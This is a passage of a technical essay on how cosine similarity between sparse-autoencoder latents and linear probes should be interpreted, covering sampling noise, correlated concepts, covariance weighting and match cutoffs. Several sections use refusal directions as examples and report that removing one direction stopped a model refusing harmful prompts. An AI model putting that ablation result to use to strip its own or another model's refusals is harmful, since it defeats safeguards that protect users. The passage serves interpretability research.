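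The fixed positives are usually the scarcer half. A typical concept in Broden, a collection of labeled images that many researchers use, has about 50. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the squared error of a difference of means is

d/n₊ + d/n₋

With 50 positives and unlimited negatives this is d/50, the same as with 100 of each. In the example above, rerunning the probe with the same positives and fresh negatives would give almost the same direction every time, but its cosine with the true direction would still be only 0.51.

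The same expression implies that adding negatives to a balanced set can at most halve the squared error. Extra negatives do help detection when there are very few positives. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. With 1 to 10 positives, using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of a matching number raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was below 0.01.

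Classifier probes can be noisier than differences of means. Pahde and colleagues used different random seeds to draw two round clouds of points with centers five standard deviations apart, and fitted a support vector machine (SVM) to each draw. When the clouds overlapped, the SVM's direction varied widely from seed to seed, while the difference of means stayed close to the correct direction. A difference of means uses every example, but an SVM's direction depends on the few nearest the boundary, so one unusual point can change it. Pahde and colleagues also report that classifier probes are sensitive to the strength of the penalty, especially with little data.

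### Negatives and correlated concepts

More data reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't determine what the probe should measure. A difference of means describes how the positive examples differ from the negative ones, so choosing different negatives changes what the probe measures.

Refusal is a good example because the requests a model refuses are usually harmful. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They then computed two directions. Each was the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refused, minus the mean on prompts that it answered, which were benign for one direction and harmful for the other. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.47.

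The probes probably point in different directions because subtracting benign prompts leaves both harmfulness and refusal in the probe, while subtracting harmful prompts cancels the harmfulness. If the harmfulness and refusal parts were perpendicular, a cosine of 0.47 would require the harmfulness part to be about 1.9 times as long as the refusal part.

Refusing a harmless question and refusing a harmful one seem to change the model's activations in different ways. If refusing always moved the activation in the same direction, the probe for refusing benign prompts (refused minus answered) would match the probe for refusing harmful ones, but their cosine was 0.28. Sampling noise accounts for some of this difference, but probably not most of it, because independent estimates of the benign direction had a cosine of 0.77 with each other.

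The effect of a correlated concept can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose concepts A and B each occur in half of the examples, their correlation is ρ, and they add perpendicular directions a and b of length 1. As in the absorption example, the difference of means for A picks up part of the concept that accompanies it:

a + ρb

A classifier can do better. Within the class of examples that contain A, some contain B and some don't, so giving weight to b adds variation that has nothing to do with A. If the noise has variance σ² in each dimension, the discriminant filter points along

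a + [ρσ² / (σ² + (1 − ρ²)/4)] b

With σ = 0.25, so that the concept is again four standard deviations wide, the cosines with a are as follows:

| Correlation between A and B | Difference of means | Classifier probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A moderate correlation between two concepts has almost no effect on the classifier, and correlation strongly affects it only when the concepts nearly always occur together. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated 382,459 sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and made pairs of labels, such as positive sentiment and science, increasingly correlated in the training data. The scores of their logistic regression probes tracked the true labels consistently up to a correlation of about 0.5 and less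 well above it. At a correlation of 1, no method can separate the two concepts without further assumptions, but Mueller and colleagues point out that a couple of examples in which one concept occurs without the other could be enough in principle.

Natural images are full of such correlations, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how much probes rely on them. They trained an ordinary probe for an object, such as a horse, and collected 50 images without horses that the probe classified as having one. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses, so none of its training images contained a horse. Averaged over the 148 objects, the second probe was still 74% accurate at detecting the object, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe, and the two had a mean cosine of 0.62. By comparison, probes for sink and toilet, two objects that share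 a setting, had a cosine of only 0.44.

The accuracy is more informative than the 0.62, part of which is built into the procedure because the ordinary probe selected the other probe's positives. Images that score high along a direction differ from other images along that direction, whatever the direction means. But an accuracy of 74% without a single horse suggests that much of the ordinary probe's success comes from fields, fences and the like, and its test accuracy would not reveal this.

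### Concepts with several dimensions

Some disagreements arise because a single word covers several things. Suppose "refusal" has two subtypes that add perpendicular vectors of equal length. In one dataset, 90% of the refusals are of the first subtype and 10% are of the second, and in another dataset the proportions are reversed. The differences of means are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which have a cosine of 0.22. Each is a good summary of its own dataset, and more data from the same sources would not make them converge.

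Mueller and colleagues avoid part of this problem by splitting every concept with more than two values into yes-or-no questions, because such a concept may not fit in one dimension. "Subject", for example, becomes "is it news?", "is it science?" and so on. Splitting helps only when someone has noticed that there are several values, and an object's position in a picture is easy to overlook. Wenkmann and Garreau mention earlier findings that the direction for a visual concept can depend on where in the image it appears, and that probes for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when trained on different image collections.

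Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They made pairs of simulated street scenes that differed in only one way, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They then compared a probe for the presence of a pedestrian with one for the presence of a traffic barrel. If a model had a general direction for "something is there", the two probes should be similar. In InternVL3.5, both probes were accurate, but their cosine similarity was much lower than in the other models. The same was true of two probes for left and right, one trained on a truck's blinkers and the other on the side of the road where a pedestrian was walking. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that InternVL3.5 represents the particular object rather than presence in general.

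The study's lowest cosines, at most 0.20 in any model, were between probes for the orientation of a pedestrian and of a bicycle. These probes were inaccurate, so their disagreement is weak evidence about the concept. Sampling noise also lowers all the cosines in the study, because each probe had thousands of weights but only about 800 training images. The natural baseline would be the cosine between two pedestrian probes trained on different streets.

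Probes trained on different mixtures of concepts can agree exactly only if the network's representation is unusually orderly. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves this for yes-or-no concepts. If probes trained by gradient descent on any allowed subset of concept combinations classify every combination correctly and give identical probabilities, then each concept must add its own fixed vector, whatever else is present, and the vectors for different concepts must be perpendicular.

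As an example of the second condition, suppose "red" and "round" each add a vector of length 1, and the two vectors are 70 degrees apart. One researcher trains a maximum-margin probe for red on three activations, one with neither concept, one with red alone and one with round alone. This probe is perpendicular to the vector for round, because it must not react to round. Another researcher trains the same kind of probe on activations with neither concept, red alone and both together. This probe points along the vector for red. Both probes classify all four combinations correctly, but they are 20 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. If the vectors for red and round were 90 degrees apart, the two probes would point in the same direction.

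Uselis and colleagues found only part of this structure in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. Different concepts were nearly perpendicular, but a concept's own part of the activation sometimes took up a few dimensions instead of one. We should therefore expect some disagreement between probes even in good models.

### Different directions with similar effects

The usual way to test whether a network uses a probe's direction is to add that direction to the activations and observe how the output changes. Directions that are far apart can pass this test equally well, so it may not show which probe to choose.

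Joad and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a person. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06, for incomplete requests and a dataset designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, to 0.92, for hate speech and help with crimes. Yet adding any of the eleven to the model's activations made it refuse more, with nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. The choice of direction affected the wording of the response more than the decision to refuse. Adding the direction for incomplete requests, for instance, made the model claim not to understand.

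Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect. At the highest strength for Gemma-2-9B-it, every direction made the model refuse at least 98% of harmful prompts and 88% of benign ones, which leaves little room for differences. The directions differed more when they were removed to prevent refusals. On a test set where Gemma normally refused half of the harmful prompts, removing the direction for help with crimes reduced that share to zero, while removing the direction for requests that treat the model as a person left it at 45%.

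Joad and colleagues also looked at the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs. For each kind of refusal they listed the 1,000 latents whose frequency of activation differed most between refused and answered prompts. In the middle of the three layers they examined, 517 latents were on all eleven lists. They conclude that the eleven directions are different mixtures of largely the same latents, which would explain how distant directions can have a common effect. (Most of the eleven used the same pool of benign prompts for comparison, which probably makes the lists more alike.)

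Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this is a general limit. For small changes, adding a vector v to an activation changes the model's output scores by Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the scores are to the activation. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so no test of the outputs can tell them apart. This argument is sound for a single prompt, but J changes with the prompt, so a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may affect the outputs on another.

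Their experiments are less convincing. They computed steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two small language models, and found that adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 hardly changed the effect. This is a weak test if the steering vector is much longer than 1, because adding the random vector then hardly changes its direction. They also compared the difference of means with the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting texts differed little on the trait. But vectors with a cosine of −0.54 push in partly opposite directions, so the results could also be similar because neither vector had much effect at that strength.

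### When do probes agree?

Against all this, probes for a well-defined contrast can be remarkably consistent. Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered benign ones from a large pool and compared each difference of means with the direction from the whole pool of almost 20,000. Over 100 draws the average cosine was 0.96, and the lowest was 0.90. Within a single kind of refusal, two such small probes typically had a cosine of at least 0.95 with each other. (For hate speech and professional advice the pools contained only 50 prompts to refuse, so any two samples of 32 shared at least 14 of them. But requests that treat the model as a person had a pool of 1,500, and those probes agreed just as well.)

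These cosines are higher than the 0.26 that 200 examples gave in the sampling-noise table because the classes are farther apart relative to the variance within them. For two probes from 64 examples each to have a cosine of 0.98, the formula requires Δ² to be about three times T, the total variance within a class. In the table, Δ² was 16 and T was 2,304, a ratio of 0.007. Joad and colleagues read the activations at one fixed position just before the model's reply, where whether the model is about to refuse may affect the activations more than most other differences between prompts do. A concept that accounts for only a small part of the variation in the activations would need far more examples to reach the same cosine.

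The agreement also weakens as soon as the data change in more than the luck of the draw:

| What differed from the reference direction | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| A random draw of 32 + 32 prompts from the same pool | 0.96 |
| A different dataset, same contrast | 0.70 |
| Harmful instead of benign prompts as negatives | 0.47 |

Probes agree closely when they share a method, a source of examples and a set of negatives, and when the concept has a large effect on the activations. Most published comparisons between latents and probes use only one of each, so they don't cover the conditions in the table's other rows.

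The part of the disagreement that comes from sampling noise is cheap to measure. Split the examples into two halves, compute a difference of means on each, and call the cosine between them c. The probe from all the examples then has a cosine of about

√(2c / (1 + c))

with the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give. If c is 0.5, for example, the full probe's cosine is about 0.82. This check can't reveal a badly chosen set of negatives or a correlated concept, because both halves contain the same mistake. For that, a researcher needs a second dataset that somebody put together in a different way.

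## How much can a change of probe or of coordinates move the cosine?

Replacing one probe with another can move a latent's cosine from 0.6 to anywhere between 0.19 and 0.89, even if the two probes have a cosine of 0.9 with each other. Stretching the activation space can also change the cosine between a latent and a probe, even if each still gives every input the same score as before.

### Replacing one probe with another

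Suppose a latent's vector v has a cosine of c with a probe p, and p has a cosine of ρ with another probe, q. If all three vectors have length 1, then v and q each split into a part along p and a part perpendicular to p:

v = cp + √(1 − c²)·y

q = ρp + √(1 − ρ²)·z

Here y and z are vectors of length 1, both perpendicular to p. Taking the dot product of v and q gives

cos(v, q) = cρ + √(1 − c²)·√(1 − ρ²)·(y·z)

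The last factor, y·z, is itself a cosine. Setting it to −1 and 1 gives the lowest and highest possible values, the same limits that applied earlier to a probe and a latent's two vectors.

In *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, Schubert (2021) derives the same bounds from angles to speed up searches through large collections of vectors. The angle between v and q is at most the sum of their angles to p and at least the difference between those angles. These bounds are tight, so c and ρ alone can't narrow the range further.

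With c = 0.6 and ρ = 0.9, the middle of the range is 0.54 and the square roots multiply to 0.35, so the range runs from 0.19 to 0.89. It is wide because a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. Rotating a classifier's direction by a moderate angle may reduce its performance only slightly. When Walker rotated trained concept vectors in two and three dimensions, the classification loss stayed relatively low over a considerable part of the rotation.

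The refusal probes that Joad and colleagues compared had average cosines of 0.96, 0.70 and 0.47, depending on what differed between them. For a latent with a cosine of 0.6 with one probe, the possible cosines with the other are as follows:

| What differs between the probes | Cosine between the probes | Lowest | cρ | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of prompts | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
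| Dataset | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Negatives | 0.47 | −0.42 | 0.28 | 0.99 |

If the probes differ only by random error, y and z are unrelated and the latent's new cosine should be close to cρ. The cosine between two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions is typically about 0.02, so in the example with ρ = 0.9, the new cosine would typically differ from 0.54 by about 0.007. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective number at under 100 for its data, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. With errors spread over 100 dimensions, the typical deviation from 0.54 would still be only about 0.035.

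Random error also multiplies every latent's cosine by roughly the same ρ. This can push a latent's cosine below a fixed threshold, but it rarely changes which latent ranks highest.

A systematic difference between probes can raise or lower a latent's cosine. In the earlier case of two concepts, A and B, with perpendicular directions a and b and a correlation of 0.5, a clean probe for A points along a, while the difference of means points along a + 0.5b. These two probes have a cosine of 0.89. Latents along 0.6a + 0.8b and 0.6a − 0.8b both have a cosine of 0.6 with the clean probe, but their cosines with the difference of means are 0.89 and 0.18, respectively. At a threshold of 0.8, matching by the difference of means would therefore pair concept A with the first latent, which points more toward B than toward A.

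### The ceiling set by probe noise

Even a perfect latent has a cosine below 1 with a noisy probe. Suppose a researcher splits the examples into two disjoint halves and trains a probe on each. As in the earlier calculation for two independent samples, the cosine between the probes, r, is about the square of each probe's cosine with t, the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give. Each probe's cosine with t is therefore about √r, or 0.8 for r = 0.64. A latent that points exactly along t should therefore have a cosine of about 0.8 with either probe, and it would almost certainly fail a threshold of 0.9. (For one probe trained on all the examples, the earlier formula raises this ceiling to 0.88.)

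If a latent's cosine with t is c, its measured cosine with one of the half-data probes should be about c√r. Dividing the measured cosine by √r therefore estimates the true cosine. With √r = 0.8, a measured cosine of 0.6 suggests a true cosine of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

This is a geometric version of a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904 for correlations between noisy measurements. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the classical form, in which a test score's correlation with the true score equals the square root of the test's reliability, to work out how well any network could predict people's ratings of images. When both measurements are noisy, the true correlation is multiplied by the square root of each one's reliability, as *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) explains. The cosine between two probes needs both factors, but the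 cosine between a latent and a probe needs only the probe's, because the latent's vector is a fixed part of the dictionary. If two probes each have a reliability of 0.64 and their measured cosine is 0.6, the corrected cosine is 0.6/0.64, or about 0.94. Probes that look quite different may therefore be estimates of almost the same direction.

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to directions inside a language model. To compare a direction for false negatives with one for false positives, the researchers split the patients into two halves, computed each direction on both halves, and took the cosine between its two estimates. They then judged the cosine between the false-negative and false-positive directions against these split-half cosines instead of against 1.

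According to *Measured or Real?* (2026), Spearman's correction assumes that the noise averages to zero, that the errors in the two measurements are independent, and that nothing shifts every measurement in the same way. Probe experiments can easily violate these assumptions. In the earlier example, probes that shared the same 50 positives were nearly identical, although their cosine with the true direction was only 0.51. A researcher who split only the negatives would therefore get an r, and an estimated ceiling, close to 1, so the split has to include the positives too.

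The correction also becomes unstable when r is small. If the true r is 0.04 but the measured value is 0.01, the researcher divides by 0.1 instead of 0.2, which doubles the corrected cosine. With a probe that noisy, it makes more sense to collect more examples.

### Stretching the activation space

The cosine depends on the coordinates of the activation space, and more data can't remove that dependence. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask which quantities stay the same when those coordinates change. Rotation and uniform scaling leave a cosine unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others can change it.

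Patterns and filters respond to a stretch in opposite ways, as in Pahde and colleagues' experiment with a stretched axis. If a matrix A turns every activation x into Ax, then a decoder vector or difference of means v becomes Av. An encoder vector or classifier probe w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to give every input the same score as before. Suppose the stretch doubles the first axis:

| Pair of vectors | Before | Cosine | After | Cosine |
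|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector, difference of means | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 0.71 | (2, 0), (2, 1) | 0.89 |
| Encoder vector, classifier probe | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0), (0.5, 1) | 0.45 |

Every latent is exactly as active on every input as it was before, yet one cosine has risen and the other has fallen.

This matters most where the network's axes are arbitrary. An attention head, for example, compares query vectors with key vectors by dot product. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its transposed inverse leaves those dot products unchanged. Two copies of a network could therefore behave identically even though the cosine between the same two keys is different in each copy. As Yao and colleagues point out, this change does not affect the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, so it gives no reason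 to distrust cosines there.

SAE training also gives a reason to use ordinary cosines. It minimizes the squared length of the reconstruction error. Among linear changes of coordinates, only rotations and reflections preserve that length for every possible error, so stretching the activations before training could lead to a different dictionary. Ordinary lengths and angles already affect which latents the SAE learns, so using them again to compare decoder vectors isn't strange.

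Yao and colleagues consider the objection that researchers are studying one particular trained network, and that its geometry is a fact about that network regardless of how other networks might have turned out. They accept this, but ask for evidence that the geometry recurs across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than that network. This is a mild restriction for someone who only wants to know whether one dictionary has a latent for a concept.

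### The covariance-weighted cosine

The covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, avoids the problem by using the spread of the activations. For an encoder vector e, a classifier probe w and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, it is

cos_Σ(e, w) = eᵀΣw / (√(eᵀΣe)·√(wᵀΣw))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the latent's pre-activation, e·x plus a bias, and the probe's score, w·x plus an offset, over the activations used to compute Σ. The numerator, eᵀΣw, is the covariance of these two quantities, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, since eᵀΣe and wᵀΣw are their variances. A stretch that leaves both quantities unchanged for every input can't change their correlation.

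Now take the within-class covariance from the earlier two-dimensional example:

Σ = [[1.25, 1], [1, 1.25]]

Let the encoder vector be e = (1, 0) and the probe w = (1.25, −1). The plain cosine is 0.78. For the weighted one, Σw = (0.5625, 0), so eᵀΣw = 0.5625. The variances are eᵀΣe = 1.25 and wᵀΣw = 0.703. The weighted cosine is

0.5625 / √(1.25 × 0.703) = 0.60

The weighted cosine is lower because the encoder vector (1, 0) lets through the distractor that the probe cancels. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) shows that if Σ is the within-class covariance and w is the best filter, the weighted cosine is the signal-to-noise ratio of e divided by the best possible ratio. The signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between the two class means along a direction, in standard deviations. Here it is 0.89 for the latent and 1.49 for the probe,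 so the weighted cosine is 0.89/1.49 = 0.60.

The weighted cosine rises to 0.68 when Σ is computed from both classes together, in equal numbers, because the gap between the classes then adds to the variance along both directions. A researcher who reports a weighted cosine therefore has to say which covariance it uses.

The evidence for the weighted version comes from comparisons between probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about fictional worlds, also worked on another, such as logical claims. The weighted cosine between two datasets' probes accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte covered three language models and 24 datasets about truth, gender and general language tasks. In that study, the weighted cosine accounted for at least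 93% of the variation in every condition, while the plain cosine accounted for as little as 6%.

Their theory explains why the relationship is close to a straight line. If the classes are equally common, the scores are bell-shaped and the best filter separates the classes very well, then a direction with signal-to-noise ratio s has

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to a point. Both rise in a similar S shape. At s = 1 the weighted cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, and at s = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92. So a direction with a weighted cosine well short of 1 can still be a good detector.

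All the correlations between neurons seem to matter. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte kept only each neuron's own variance, the share of variation explained by the weighted cosine on the general language datasets fell from 94% to 0.2%. Rescaling each neuron separately therefore can't replace using the full covariance matrix.

They mention matching SAE latents as a possible use of the weighted cosine, but didn't test it. The theory should also apply when comparing an encoder vector with a classifier probe, as long as it is used to predict the AUROC of the latent's pre-activation. The latent's activation also depends on its cutoff. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) reports a test in which shifting activations along a probe's direction left AUROC unchanged, but accuracy at the previously calibrated threshold fell to 0.55. Such shifts don't change a correlation either.

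The weighted version also requires more work, which removes part of the plain cosine's main advantage. Anyone with enough activations to estimate Σ could instead run them through the encoder and, if they are labeled, measure each latent's AUROC directly. The weighted cosine still saves work when there are many concepts, because one covariance matrix from ordinary text can be used for all of them. But on ordinary text a rare concept contributes almost nothing to the correlation, which may then mostly reflect other things that the latent and the probe both respond to.

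### Whitening

The covariance can also be built into the coordinates. Whitening multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2), after which the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. A classifier probe w becomes Σ^(1/2)w. Its pattern, Σw, becomes

Σ^(−1/2)Σw = Σ^(1/2)w

A filter and its pattern therefore point the same way after whitening. This applies to an ideal latent's encoder and decoder vectors and to the classifier probe and the difference of means, so comparing either latent vector with either probe gives the same cosine.

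In the weighted cosine example, the plain cosine between (1, 0) and the classifier probe, (1.25, −1), is 0.78 whether (1, 0) is an encoder vector or a decoder vector. The whitened cosine is 0.60 if (1, 0) is an encoder vector, but 1 if it is a decoder vector, because (1, 0) is exactly the probe's pattern. So a researcher has to know whether a latent's vector is a filter or a pattern before whitening it.

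For two patterns, a decoder vector d and a difference of means p, the whitened dot product is dᵀΣ⁻¹p. The inverse gives the most weight to directions in which the activations vary least. If most of the variation lies in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, small errors in the remaining thousands can dominate the result. The form for encoder vectors multiplies by Σ instead, which reduces the weight of those directions.

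The plain cosine can be informative too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reported a high correlation between decoder cosines and activations, which accounts for 87% of the variation among pairs with a cosine above 0.5. However, those were pairs of latents, rather than a latent paired with a probe.

### The causal inner product

No alternative to the plain cosine is standard for matching latents to probes. One candidate, from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), gets its geometry from the model's vocabulary instead of its activations. In the last step of a language model, the probability of the next word depends on the dot product of a context vector λ and a word vector γ. Stretching the word vectors and applying the inverse stretch to the context vectors can change the angles between word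 vectors but leaves every probability unchanged, so training doesn't determine which angles are right.

Park and colleagues choose one by asking that concepts which can vary independently be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its language reveals almost nothing about its gender. This narrows the options but leaves as many free numbers as there are dimensions. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing those numbers, and take the simplest option:

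⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

This amounts to whitening by the covariance of the word vectors. In tests on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product, and the exceptions tended to be related, such as pairs of languages. Multiplying a word-space direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ also gave a vector that could steer the model. Adding the male-to-female vector raised the model's preference for "queen" over "king" without changing its preference for "King" over "king".

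The steering result is better evidence than the orthogonality. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, reports that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal, and whitening can make them more so. Uselis and colleagues also found that different concepts are nearly orthogonal in the ordinary coordinates of image models, so orthogonality alone doesn't show that a special inner product is needed.

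A more basic problem for SAEs is that researchers usually train them on middle layers, which Park and colleagues say they don't address. Their argument depends on the final dot product with the word vectors, and many steps of computation separate a middle layer from that point. Using the causal inner product in a middle layer assumes that the vocabulary's geometry also holds there, which would need its own test.

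### Comparing what sets of probes can see

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, suggest comparing whole spaces instead of single directions. If a set of probes forms the rows of a matrix W, adding a vector n with Wn = 0 to an activation changes none of their scores. Ignoring all such vectors leaves the probe-visible space. They prove that if the probes of two networks give the same family of scores on the same inputs, a linear map matches the networks' probe-visible spaces exactly, even if the rest of the networks' activations have nothing in common.

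Lee and Kondor used this to move safety probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without labels for Mistral. With a set of 11 probes, the AUROC on five concepts ranged from 0.67 for jailbreaking to 0.97 for sentiment. They also measured how much of a new probe's direction lay in the span of the existing ones. For privacy violations, left out of a set of eight probes, this in-span fraction was only 0.014. Transfer through the probe-visible space then gave an AUROC of 0.68 on Mistral, compared with 0.93 for a map between the full activations. They treat the low fraction as a useful warning that the set doesn't cover the concept. But 0.68 is still well above chance, probably because the concepts in the set are correlated with privacy violations. A small in-span fraction therefore doesn't mean the probes carry no information about the concept.

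They compared networks, but the idea could be adapted to latents. In the earlier example of a concept that adds two perpendicular directions, u₁ and u₂, a latent along u₁ had a cosine of 1, 0 or 0.71 depending on the probe. Its cosine with its projection onto the span of several good probes would be 1 as long as the probes covered both directions. The probes would need to cover the concept and little else, because even a random vector in d dimensions has a cosine of about √(k/d) with its projection onto the span of k probes. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that is 0.07 for 10 probes but 0.47 for 500.

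This approach also depends partly on the choice of coordinates. A latent that lies exactly in the span of the probes stays there under any stretch, provided that the latent and the probes are all filters or all patterns. But how close any other latent comes to the span depends on lengths and angles, so a researcher who wants to score near misses still has to choose between plain and weighted coordinates.

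## What cosine is high enough to count as a match?

Published cutoffs for similar comparisons range from 0.025 to 0.9. Most come from work that compares latents with each other, and a cutoff that suits one purpose is a poor guide to another.

### Cutoffs in use

Some related rules don't involve probes. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a limited set of latents for each dataset and skips any candidate too similar to one already chosen. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Discover-then-Name* (2024) study CLIP, a model that maps images and text to vectors in the same space. Both compare latents with CLIP's vectors for words instead of probe directions.

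| Source | Vectors compared | Cutoff | What passing means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | Latent and letter probe | 0.025 | The latent may be absorbing the letter |
| Bal | Decoder vector and difference of means, GPT-2 | 0.5 | The concept has a match |
| Bal | Decoder vector and true direction, toy network | 0.90 | The direction has a match |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* | Decoder vectors of a large and a small dictionary | 0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma Scope | The small dictionary already has the latent's information |
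| Paulo and Belrose | Encoder and decoder vectors from two training runs | 0.7 on both | Both runs learned the latent |
| *AnyBottle* | Decoder vectors in one dictionary | 0.6 | The latent is a near-duplicate |
| *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* | Latent and word vector | 0.42 | The latent stands for the word |
| *Discover-then-Name* | Decoder vector and word vector | None | The latent takes the name of the closest word |

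Chanin and colleagues confirm absorption by measuring how much the model's answer changes when they remove a latent. This is slow, so they first use a cosine cutoff to discard latents that plainly don't align with the probe. They report that nearly any cutoff between 0 and 0.05 would work equally well, and they chose the middle, 0.025. A cutoff this low lets in many candidates, so they remove the wrong ones by also requiring a latent to affect the answer by at least 1.0 more than the next latent does.

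A cutoff of 0.025 is too low, on its own, to rule out chance matches. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a probe and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or 0.021, so about 1,900 of 16,384 random latents would pass. The highest cosine among M random directions in d dimensions is about √(2 ln M / d), which is 0.09 here. This formula gives a slight overestimate, and the 0.08 given earlier is closer. The cosine expected by chance also depends heavily on the number of dimensions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* works in 64 dimensions, where the closest of 1,024 random vectors reaches about 0.41, so a cutoff of 0.4 would not rule out chance matches in that space, although it is far above chance in Gemma.

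*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gets its two values by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measuring the change in reconstruction error. A latent with new information reduces the error, while one that repeats what the smaller dictionary already has increases it. With the GPT-2 dictionaries, latents tended to reduce the error if their highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and to increase it if the cosine was above 0.7. The same test gave a cutoff of about 0.4 for the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

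Paulo and Belrose chose 0.7 because the cosines between matched latents had two peaks, one at a high value and one at a low value. This is sensible because a cutoff between two groups can move a little without changing the number of matches much. In their examples, two latents with a similarity of 0.75 both respond to percent signs, while in a pair at 0.44 one responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. But below 0.7 they deliberately picked pairs in which the second latent had a poor explanation, so the contrast is partly a result of that selection.

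Papers also reuse cutoffs without the reasons behind them. Droste and colleagues use 0.4 and 0.7 as reference values and cite Paulo and Belrose for both, but Paulo and Belrose define shared latents by 0.7 alone. The reconstruction experiment gave 0.4 for Gemma Scope, while Droste and colleagues apply that value mainly to a different model, Pythia-160M, and to a different question, whether one latent affects another later in the network.

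A matching rule can do without a cutoff only if its results won't be used to count matches. Chanin and colleagues used such a rule to pick one latent for each letter. *Discover-then-Name* likewise gives every latent the closest word in a large vocabulary, even if that word is not very close. Concept coverage calculated this way would be 100% for any dictionary.

### What the number means

The square of the cosine is the share of the probe direction's squared length that lies along the latent. This share is about half (49%) at the popular cutoff of 0.7, 36% at 0.6, 16% at 0.4, and less than 0.1% at 0.025.

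A cosine of 0.7 with a probe does not make a latent the only match. If two latents each have a cosine of c with the same probe and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is c², which is 0.49 for c = 0.7. Many latents can therefore pass a cutoff of 0.7 while differing considerably from one another.

*Beyond SAEs* has an example from CLIP, though it uses a latent instead of a probe. A standard SAE had one latent for beer bottles. A dictionary trained with a different method, which optimizes the activations separately for each input, had five latents whose decoder cosines with that latent were above 0.7. These five responded to narrower features, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, and their cosines with each other were about 0.5, close to the calculated value. If a probe for beer bottles pointed along the standard SAE's latent, all five would count as matches at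 a threshold of 0.7, even though none of them detects beer bottles in general.

### From cosine to detection

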